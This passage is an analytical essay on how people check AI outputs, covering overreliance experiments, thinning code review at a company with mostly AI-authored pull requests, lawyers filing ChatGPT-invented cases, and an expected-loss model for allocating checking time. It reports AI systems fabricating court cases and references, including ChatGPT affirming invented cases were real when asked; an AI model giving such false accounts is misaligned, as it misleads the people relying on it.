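The highlighted route clearly helped in the large mazes but made no clear difference in the small ones, which people could easily solve without it. The data did not confirm Vasconcelos and colleagues' prediction that it would also help in the medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, presumably because following them through a maze is hard work. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. They saw only about 45 wrong suggestions in total, so the true acceptance rate could still be several percent.

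Raising the bonus fiftyfold also reduced overreliance, but apparently by less than highlighting the route did. The expected-loss rule implies roughly this result. At the studies' usual pay of $12 an hour, participants earned a third of a cent per second. Catching and correcting every wrong suggestion would have earned them about 10 cents a maze at the higher bonus, or 30 seconds' pay, and 0.2 cents at the lower one, less than a second's pay. Accepting a suggestion for a large maze is sensible when only a cent is at stake. At 50 cents, checking by following a highlighted route is worthwhile if it takes ten seconds, but solving the maze from scratch may not be.

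The fall in overreliance may not mean people decided to check more, because a highlighted route raises α and would help them catch more errors in the same amount of time. The effect of the bonus is better evidence that people chose to check more, since the bonus didn't change the maze. The last study also tested whether people value easier checks. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation for fewer. They gave up about 19 more credits, worth about 2 cents, for a highlighted route than for written directions.

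### Sources that few people open

Every wrong answer in the mazes came with an explanation that visibly failed, but a language model can write a fluent justification for a false answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Sources also increased reliance on right answers, though by less, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent. Readers can notice an inconsistency without knowing the right answer, just as they can see that a maze route crosses a wall.

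These results fit the idea that checks help when they take little effort, but sources may reduce overreliance in another way. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), studies have found that explanations and links to evidence can reduce overreliance even though few people inspect the evidence. A link makes checking easier only for people who open it. Those few might account for the whole reduction, or an odd-looking source might make other people doubt the answer without reading further.

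Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, such as by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions, but also fewer right ones. Blanchard and colleagues describe a similar problem in a study of three interventions for language models. All three reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the model only when it was right. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

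### Twice as many changes to review

Checks that take minutes each can add up to many hours when someone has to do hundreds of them. Suppose a reviewer spends 11.5 minutes on each output, as in the earlier $1,000 example, and finds 90% of the errors. If the number of outputs doubles and the reviewer's hours stay the same, each output gets 5.75 minutes and the reviewer finds 68% of the errors. The share of errors missed rises from 10% to 32%, and there are twice as many outputs, so about six times as many errors get through even though the reviewer is working just as hard.

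He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company where the load on reviewers doubled. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity within twelve months. The company measured productivity in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

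The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Human review covered a smaller share of the work and became thinner:

| | Before the increase | At the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
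| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

In absolute terms, reviewers as a group commented more. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, and the number that received a written comment rose by about two thirds. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without a comment. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. The median length of a pull request also rose, from 35 to 61 lines.

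As with permission prompts, an approval doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read, and half of all pull requests were getting silent approvals even before the increase. Other measures suggest that reviewers pay more attention to AI-authored pull requests. He and colleagues compared these with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging or closing, though that time includes waiting as well as reading.

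The company kept up mainly because fewer pull requests received written comments, which brought overall waiting times down. Among those that did receive one, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026.

### What a flat revert rate can show

When a change causes trouble, developers can undo it with a *revert*. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while human review was shrinking. The merge rate changed little, falling from 91% to 85%. Developers who submitted AI-authored pull requests opened more bug fixes in the following week, but their new features increased by nearly as much (5.3 and 4.8 percentage points, respectively).

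The revert rate stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It should have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious errors that would otherwise show up quickly, and nothing had replaced those reviewers. The automated reviewers may have been catching what people used to catch, or human review may never have prevented many reverts. In either case, cutting back on human review may have been reasonable.

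But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem. If changes became twice as likely to be faulty and people became half as likely to notice each fault, the revert rate would stay the same. The revert rate also misses faults that surface a year later, code that becomes hard to maintain, and problems that developers fix with a new change instead of a revert. The researchers estimate that by April 2026, AI use had increased bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. They can't tell whether those fixes were for old bugs or new ones. The merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the review that decides what gets merged had become more automated.

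The company's target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for finding problems in them. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers skip checks because their employer bears most of the loss. Here, the employer's own target also made workers who skipped checks look more productive.

### Telling people that they are responsible

People may put less effort into a shared task because each feels less responsible for it, which psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*. The same could happen when people share a task with a machine. To test a remedy, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, had 93 people, mostly psychology students, use an AI dashboard to choose job applicants. In each of two tasks, participants had up to ten minutes to select five of ten applicants. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, which participants could discover only by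 opening the applicants' individual pages.

All participants received a basic description of the dashboard. One group also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check the ratings. Another group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These are the averages for the first task:

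| | Basic description | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds on applicants' main pages | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Clicks on those pages | 27.5 | 33.3 | 32.0 |
| Seconds on detailed pages | 48 | 74 | 55 |
| Detailed pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of five | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

How careful the warned group seemed depends on the measure. Its members spent the least time on the main pages, but they clicked more and visited almost twice as many detailed pages as the group given the basic description. Only the difference in detailed pages was statistically significant. In the second task, the warned group spent about twice as long as the basic group on transcripts of applicants' chatbot interviews (32 seconds compared with 15).

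The warning didn't lead to significantly better choices in either task. People who visited more pages tended to choose better applicants, but most participants already chose at least four of the five suitable ones, so there was little room for improvement. The warned group still rated its own decisions more highly than the basic group did.

Telling people about their responsibility made them feel more responsible but did not significantly change how they checked, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect. In the first task, the 95% interval for the difference in detailed pages visited ran from about 4 fewer to 8 more, compared with an average of 8.3 pages in the basic group.

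Earlier experiments by Skitka and colleagues, which Kupfer and colleagues summarise, had more success. In a flight simulation, people who were responsible for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions checked the automated system more and made better decisions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that making people responsible for how they decide helps, but making them responsible for the outcome doesn't. This explanation doesn't fit their own experiment well, because they told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the other groups may already have felt responsible, because participants in an experiment expect the researchers to evaluate them.

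In another of the flight simulations, two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. One explanation is that each crew member leaves some of the checking to the other. If two people each independently catch 70% of errors, they catch 91% together, but if each relaxes and catches only 45%, they catch about 70% together, no more than one careful person would. People who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify did better than those who were only prompted to verify. Explaining how the machine can mislead people may therefore help more than reminding them to check.

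### Lawyers who did not look up their cases

A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist risks a fine, a damaged reputation and the client's claim. Searching for the case in a legal database takes a minute or two. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. By November 2025, the database had more than 500 cases.

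In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, a passenger's lawyers cited several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, who had done the research, told the court he hadn't realised that ChatGPT could make up cases. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, but that check had almost no chance of finding the error. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading the cases because he trusted Schwartz. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to notify their client and the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

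In Lacey v. State Farm, a 2025 insurance dispute in California, two law firms worked on the same brief. A lawyer at one firm outlined it with AI tools and sent the outline to the other firm, whose lawyers used it without knowing AI had helped write it. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About 9 of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The special master, whom the court had appointed to oversee part of the dispute, found some of the cases persuasive and discovered the problem when he tried to look them up. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,100.

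The cost of checking can't explain much. If each of the 27 citations took two minutes to look up and the lawyer's time was worth $500 an hour, checking them all would have cost $450. Counting only the $31,100 penalty, that was worthwhile if the chance of such a penalty was above about 1.4%. But if Schwartz really expected no invented cases, he had no reason under the expected-loss rule to look up his citations. In the second case, the lawyers who received the outline may have assumed that the person who wrote it had checked it. LoDuca seems to have made a similar assumption about Schwartz.

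A list of such cases can't show how often lawyers skip checks, because it leaves out the filings that were fine. Five hundred cases would be one in 10,000 if they came from 5 million AI-assisted filings, but one in 100 if they came from 50,000. The list also misses invented citations that nobody noticed, and it includes filings by people who had no lawyer. A rise in the count could mean that lawyers check less, more people use AI, or judges and opposing lawyers have become better at spotting invented citations.

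To estimate the rate, researchers would have to look up every citation in a random sample of filings. Automated tools could make this cheaper. *HALLMARK* (2026), which evaluates tools for checking academic references, reports that rule-based tools cost a fraction of a cent per reference, about a hundredth of what a language model costs. Legal citations would need their own tools, and a person would still have to review the flagged citations, because many of them are real when fake citations are rare. Checking that a real case supports the lawyer's argument also takes longer than checking that the case exists.

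### Researchers who check later

Academic researchers also have good reason to care about invented sources and usually know how to check for them. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 11 doctoral students and 5 postdoctoral researchers use language models for research tasks they had already planned. Participants described their thinking aloud for half an hour and didn't know in advance that the study was about verification.

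Many people weighed the effort of a check against what they would learn from it. Six people noticed inaccuracies and explicitly accepted them. One saw that a summary named the wrong version of a model but carried on because the difference didn't matter for her purpose. She did check where a paper's data came from, because that was central to her task.

Six participants put off checking until they needed the material for their own work. This can be efficient, since a researcher who collects ten claims and uses two avoids eight checks. But the unchecked claims may already have influenced which ideas the researcher pursued, and the researcher can easily forget which ones still need checking.

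Other decisions are harder to defend. Participants often accepted summaries of papers they didn't know, but checked particular points in summaries of familiar papers. They checked where they could recognise an error, not necessarily where errors were most likely. One participant found that a quotation was accurate and then didn't check the next two. Nine said they didn't trust language models but used them because they were useful.

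Checking also took more work than it should have. Some links led to missing or unrelated pages. One researcher asked for sources three times and received fabricated references in academic format. Others searched a paper for a phrase from the model's summary and found nothing, because the model had reworded the paper's text. For these people, α was low because the evidence was hard to find, even though they had the skills to judge it. The study didn't measure how many errors participants missed, and it was too small, with 16 people in half-hour sessions, to show how common these habits are.

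People describe their own checking more favorably. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, and 51% said they do so selectively. A quarter said they decide whether to check based on the likely consequences of an error, for example by checking material for a university essay but not answers to casual questions. If "always" meant every claim, the 38% figure is hard to reconcile with what Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed, although the two studies involved different people.

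When researchers skip a check, they may pass the work on to others. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that the burden of verifying a scientific work falls on each reader who needs to rely on it. If an author skips a two-minute check of a reference, 50 careful readers can spend 100 minutes between them doing it. If each reader assumes that the author or an earlier reader has already checked, nobody does, and a false reference stays in the literature.

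## How can one tell whether scrutiny is misallocated?

Checking is misallocated if moving a minute of it from one output to another would lower the total expected loss. A missed error or a skipped check isn't proof of this. Catching a false reference in a published paper, for example, might have taken time away from checking something more important.

### Twenty minutes for three outputs

Suppose that Ines has 20 minutes to check three outputs before they go out.

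| Output | Chance that it is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Expected loss without a check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment file | 2% | $5,000 | $100 |
| Price list | 20% | $200 | $40 |
| Travel plan | 10% | $50 | $5 |

In all three outputs, she has a 1 − e^(−0.2s) probability of finding an error in s minutes of checking. Each minute therefore removes about 18% of an output's remaining expected loss, so she should always spend the next minute on the output with the most expected loss left. She starts with the payment file. After 4.6 minutes its expected loss has fallen to $40, the same as the price list's, and she then divides her time equally between the two. After 20 minutes she has spent 12.3 on the payment file and 7.7 on the price list, and each has an expected loss of about $8.60 left. She spends no time on the travel plan because its expected loss of $5 is never the largest.

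At that point, another minute would prevent the same loss on either of the outputs she checked, and less on the one she skipped. Economists call this condition *equal marginal returns*. Here is how other ways of dividing the 20 minutes compare:

| How she divides the time | Payment file | Price list | Travel plan | Expected loss that remains | Errors missed per 100 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
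| Best split | 12.3 min | 7.7 min | 0 min | $22 | 14 |
| In proportion to expected loss | 13.8 min | 5.5 min | 0.7 min | $24 | 15 |
| Equally | 6.7 min | 6.7 min | 6.7 min | $38 | 8 |
| In proportion to stakes alone | 19.0 min | 0.8 min | 0.2 min | $41 | 27 |
| In proportion to error rates alone | 1.3 min | 12.5 min | 6.3 min | $83 | 6 |
| No checking | 0 min | 0 min | 0 min | $145 | 32 |

The number of missed errors, in the last column, is a poor guide to the cost, in the column before it. Ines misses the fewest errors when she follows the error rates alone, but that split costs almost four times as much as the best one, because one or two of the six missed errors are in payment files. Under the best split, ten of the 14 missed errors are in travel plans that she never opened. A manager who looked into one of those errors would see no sign of a check and might reasonably but wrongly conclude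 that she had been careless.

Under the equal split, moving one minute of checking from the travel plan to the payment file raises the expected loss on the plan by about $0.30 and lowers it on the file by about $4.80, so the equal split is misallocated. The split in proportion to expected loss also fails the test, but perfecting it would save only $2. Almost nobody will divide their time perfectly, so the size of the possible saving matters more than whether one exists.

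The test can move one minute at a time here because each extra minute of checking an output finds less than the one before. Suppose instead that Ines has ten minutes for two sets of accounts, and that balancing either set takes all ten, with no errors showing until she finishes. If she spends five minutes on each, moving one minute changes nothing, but moving five would let her finish one set. For checks like these, the test has to move enough time to complete a whole check.

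### Was the operator complacent?

Researchers who study how people monitor machines have long disagreed about what a missed error shows. They call each look at an instrument a sample, and an operator with several instruments must choose how often to sample each one. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that complacency can be judged only against an optimal sampling rate, since someone who samples at that rate will still miss a signal that appears while they are looking elsewhere. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, quotes their objection that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing signals when the fault may lie in "poor systems design".

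Bagheri and Jamieson worked out such a standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable divided their attention less efficiently, so by this standard they did monitor poorly. But they became more efficient over time. If growing trust in the machine had made them complacent, they should have become less efficient, so Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that complacency doesn't explain their poor monitoring.

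Whether scrutiny is misallocated depends heavily on the cost function. In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so someone who watches two machines equally closely, though one fails often and the other rarely, is doing nothing wrong. In the exponential model of checking, with its costs and detection rate held fixed, the same person would be making a mistake.

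Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treat complacency as a real attentional failure. The flight simulations described earlier give this view some support. People with a steadily reliable system missed more failures than people whose system's reliability kept changing. They did no better at their other tasks, though they should have if they had been saving their attention for those tasks.

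That comparison also avoids part of Moray and Inagaki's objection. To show that scrutiny is misallocated, a researcher needs to find only one feasible division of attention that does better, not the best one. The group with the changing system seems to provide one. But the comparison leaves out effort. If constant changes made people concentrate harder for two hours, the extra detections took effort that nobody measured, and the people with the steady system may have found an easier way to do the job about as well as they cared to.

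### Misjudging a risk or accepting it

Accident investigators face the same problem after the fact. Aerossurance describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster in 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do the same after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had been a factor. Their decision probably fails the test, because one uneventful walk is almost no evidence about a risk this rare, and an accident would have killed someone. But calling the decision complacent adds little to that. When Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed track-worker accidents and incidents back to 2005, it found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Like the list of court cases about invented citations, though, these files leave out the times when nothing went wrong.

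In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word and asking instead whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Applying the test twice, once with the actual error rates and once with the rates the person believed, can help show which happened.

Suppose Ines thinks only 0.2% of payment files are wrong, a tenth of the true figure. By her estimates, the best split is 5.5 minutes for the payment file, 12.4 for the price list and 2.0 for the travel plan. She follows it exactly, which leaves an expected loss of about $40 instead of $22. Her checking is misallocated even though she has made the best use of what she believes, and giving her the correct error rate would fix it. If her split had also been poor by her own estimates, the correct rate might change nothing, and an observer would have to look for another cause,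 such as a cost of checking that the observer had left out.

### Too much checking

When Ines has a fixed 20 minutes for checking, any excess minute she spends on one output could have done more good on another. When the total isn't fixed, she could spend that minute on other work instead. If she values her time at $1 a minute, the earlier formula gives about 15 minutes for the payment file, 10 for the price list and none for the travel plan. Her time costs $25 and the remaining expected loss is $15, for a total of $40.

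Now suppose she spends 20 minutes on each of the three. The expected loss falls below $3, and anyone reviewing her work would find it exemplary. But the hour cost her $60, so she is $22 worse off than if she had stopped in time. She has made the same mistake as if she had only glanced at the payment file, because some of her minutes would have been worth more elsewhere. This mistake is harder to notice because clients don't complain about the wasted time.

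In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, fact-checkers spent over half their time on statements where the AI was confident and their involvement made the results worse. People with reliable diagnostic aids also tend to rely on them too little. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) examines one proposed explanation, which is that people become more willing to report a signal when the aid reports one and less willing when it doesn't, but adjust too little in both cases.

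Checking too little would cost Ines more than checking too much. Her expected loss from skipping all three checks is $145, while the overlong hour costs her $63 in time and losses.

### What a study would have to measure

To apply the test to real people, a researcher needs four quantities for each kind of output:

- the actual error rate, which someone has to establish independently of the person being studied;
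- the loss from an error that gets through;
- how many of the errors each minute of checking finds, for this person and this kind of output;
- what a minute of checking costs.

Most existing evidence has one or two of these.

| Kind of evidence | What it lacks |
| --- | --- |
| Experiments that pay people for using AI advice well | They set the error rates and losses, but rarely measure what an extra minute of checking finds. |
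| Coding tasks with planted defects | The errors are known, but missing one costs the participant little, and the recorded time mixes checking with repairs. |
| Logs of permission prompts | They don't show how many requests were dangerous, what the damage would have been or how long anyone read. |
| Dangerous commands shown to testers | The result is a detection rate with no loss to the tester and no reading time attached. |
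| A company's code-review records | They show comments and delays, but not how many faults remained or what those faults cost. |
| Court decisions about invented cases | They show some of the losses, but not how many filings were sound. |
| Surveys | They record beliefs and intentions, which are useful for explaining a misallocation but can't establish one. |

Visual search experiments come closest to showing whether scrutiny is misallocated, because researchers can control the rewards and how often targets appear, and can time each search. But looking for a tool in a picture of luggage is much simpler than checking a table of figures against eleven scanned reports.

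A researcher could avoid some of this work by directly measuring the value of an extra minute of checking. Ines would check her outputs as usual, then spend five more minutes on each of a random sample. If the extra minutes keep turning up costly errors in payment files and nothing in travel plans, she should move time to the payment files. This method doesn't require estimating the original error rate or assuming a shape for the detection curve, but it works poorly when errors are rare. Under the equal split, only about one payment file in 190 still contains an error after her check, so hundreds of extra checks might find one or two. Planting errors would speed this up only if they were as hard to find as the agent's own, and the researcher would still need another source for the true error rate.

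### Rules for tiered checking

Few people will measure these quantities for their own work, and several organisations and researchers have offered simpler rules. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* (Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev, 2026), a guide for life scientists, offers one of the more developed sets. It asks researchers to assess whether they can check an output independently, whether they know the field well enough to recognise an error, and what would happen if the output were wrong. Based on the answers, it recommends one of three levels of checking: a spot-check for low-stakes outputs within the researcher's expertise, a systematic check for high-stakes outputs and anything bound for publication, and validation by someone else for outputs outside the researcher's expertise, however reasonable they look.

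Much of the guide's advice agrees with the models. The consequence of an error is L, and α, the speed at which a person finds errors, depends largely on expertise. Sending unfamiliar material to an expert makes sense for anyone whose α is very low. The guide also tells researchers never to ask a model to verify its own citations. The lawyer in Mata v. Avianca relied on that check, and it failed.

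The chance of error, however, isn't one of the three dimensions. Sharpton and colleagues do say that fabrication seems to be more common on obscure subjects, and that a well-designed prompt makes errors less likely, for instance by telling the model to work only from supplied documents. But their three levels depend on stakes and expertise. Using these levels, Ines would give the payment file a systematic check and the other two outputs a spot-check. If that meant 16 minutes for the payment file and two for each of the others, the expected loss would be $34. This is slightly less than with an equal split but much more than with the best split, because two minutes is too short to check a price list that is wrong one time in five.

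Their more general advice, to spend effort in proportion to the risk an output carries, works better. If risk means expected loss, this rule gives the payment file 2.5 times as much time as the price list. The best ratio is 1.6, but the rule still leaves $24 in this example, within $2 of the best split. However, the proportional rule needs an error rate and the three levels don't, which is presumably part of their appeal.

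The rule about outside expertise also applies however small the expected loss is. An expert who charges $100 and finds 90% of errors is worth consulting only if the expected loss is above about $111. A biologist who asks a model for a rough statistical idea that she may drop by the afternoon doesn't need a statistician to validate it, but she would have to consult one if she followed the rule literally. The guide recommends less checking for administrative work, which it says only needs to be read for tone and accuracy.

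The levels also don't determine whether an output that is slow to verify should get more checking or less, and in the exponential model either can be right. Sharpton and colleagues consider code the most favourable case because researchers can test it against inputs with known answers. But they warn that code can run without an error message and still give wrong results, as in the programming experiment with silent defects.

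The guide also accounts for the chance of error, with a list of warning signs that call for immediate verification at any level. They include results that match the researcher's hypothesis perfectly, precise statistics without a source, confident recommendations in unfamiliar fields, and unfamiliar citations in the researcher's own field. Such signs are useful to the extent that they appear more often in wrong outputs than in right ones, but the guide gives no figures on this. It calls unfamiliar citations "likely fabricated", which may be too strong. Suppose 5% of a model's citations are fabricated, and all of those look unfamiliar, as do 20% of the real ones. Then about 21% of the unfamiliar citations are fabricated. That is four times the overall rate and a good reason to look them up, but most of them are real, and a literature search is useful largely because it finds unfamiliar papers.

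Sharpton and colleagues tested their prompts but did not test their levels of checking. They ran 24 prompts on six models, and all three researchers reviewed the output against their own checklist. They found few errors and describe the review as an internal check, not a benchmark. It is not yet known whether researchers who follow the three levels prevent more loss than researchers who divide the same amount of time as they see fit. An experiment could answer this by giving two groups the same outputs and the same number of hours, and having only one group follow the levels.

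### A simulation of selective checking

Simulated users are easier to study than real ones because the researcher knows every quantity in the test. *PA-User* (Zerhoudi, 2026) simulates people reading a mixture of human and AI answers to questions. Each simulated user accepts, verifies or discards an answer depending on how much they trust that kind of source, the stakes in the answer's subject and how much effort they have left. Verifying uses up effort, which partly recovers between sessions, and gives the correct result about the answer's accuracy 80% of the time.

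Zerhoudi ran 200 of these users through 50 sessions of ten answers each, then removed parts of the program to see what changed. In the table, the regret rate seems to be the share of answers that were false and that the user accepted.

| Simulated users | Share of answers verified | Regret rate, all subjects | Regret rate, medicine and finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept everything | 0% | 15.0% | 17.1% |
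| Limited effort | 34.5% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited effort | 70.2% | 7.8% | 5.1% |

In Zerhoudi's simulation, users with limited effort accepted fewer false answers in medicine and finance than users who accepted everything, but did no better on low-stakes questions from an online forum. This result doesn't show that real people concentrate their checking where it matters, because Zerhoudi set the stakes (0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for the forum) and wrote a decision rule that verifies more when the stakes are higher. Zerhoudi states that the user behaviour is simulated because no public dataset records real users deciding what to check. The stakes are based on surveys of how concerned people are about AI in each subject rather than on measured losses, and people may worry most about subjects where errors are neither the most frequent nor the most damaging.

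Zerhoudi also reports that users with limited effort achieve 94% of the reduction in high-stakes regret that unlimited effort brings, with 49% of the verification. But the published rates give a share of about 41%, since limited effort lowers high-stakes regret by 4.9 percentage points and unlimited effort by 12.0. Across all subjects, the share is 44%.

With the corrected figure, the simulated users don't look usefully selective. If the users with unlimited effort had skipped about half of their checks at random, they would have kept about half of the benefit. The users with limited effort kept slightly less. This is probably because they process answers in order of appearance and, when their effort runs out, accept answers they would have preferred to verify. A user who spends effort on a doubtful answer near the top of the list may have none left for a worse one further down. That is misallocated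 scrutiny by the test of moving a minute, and it would arise even if the user knew the stakes and error rates perfectly but couldn't see which answers came next.

The simulation also makes learning easier than it is for Ines, who never hears about some of the errors she misses. Each time simulated users accept an answer, they get a noisy signal of whether it was true, even if they never checked it. Those who accepted everything ended up with more accurate beliefs about their sources than those who verified a third of the answers.
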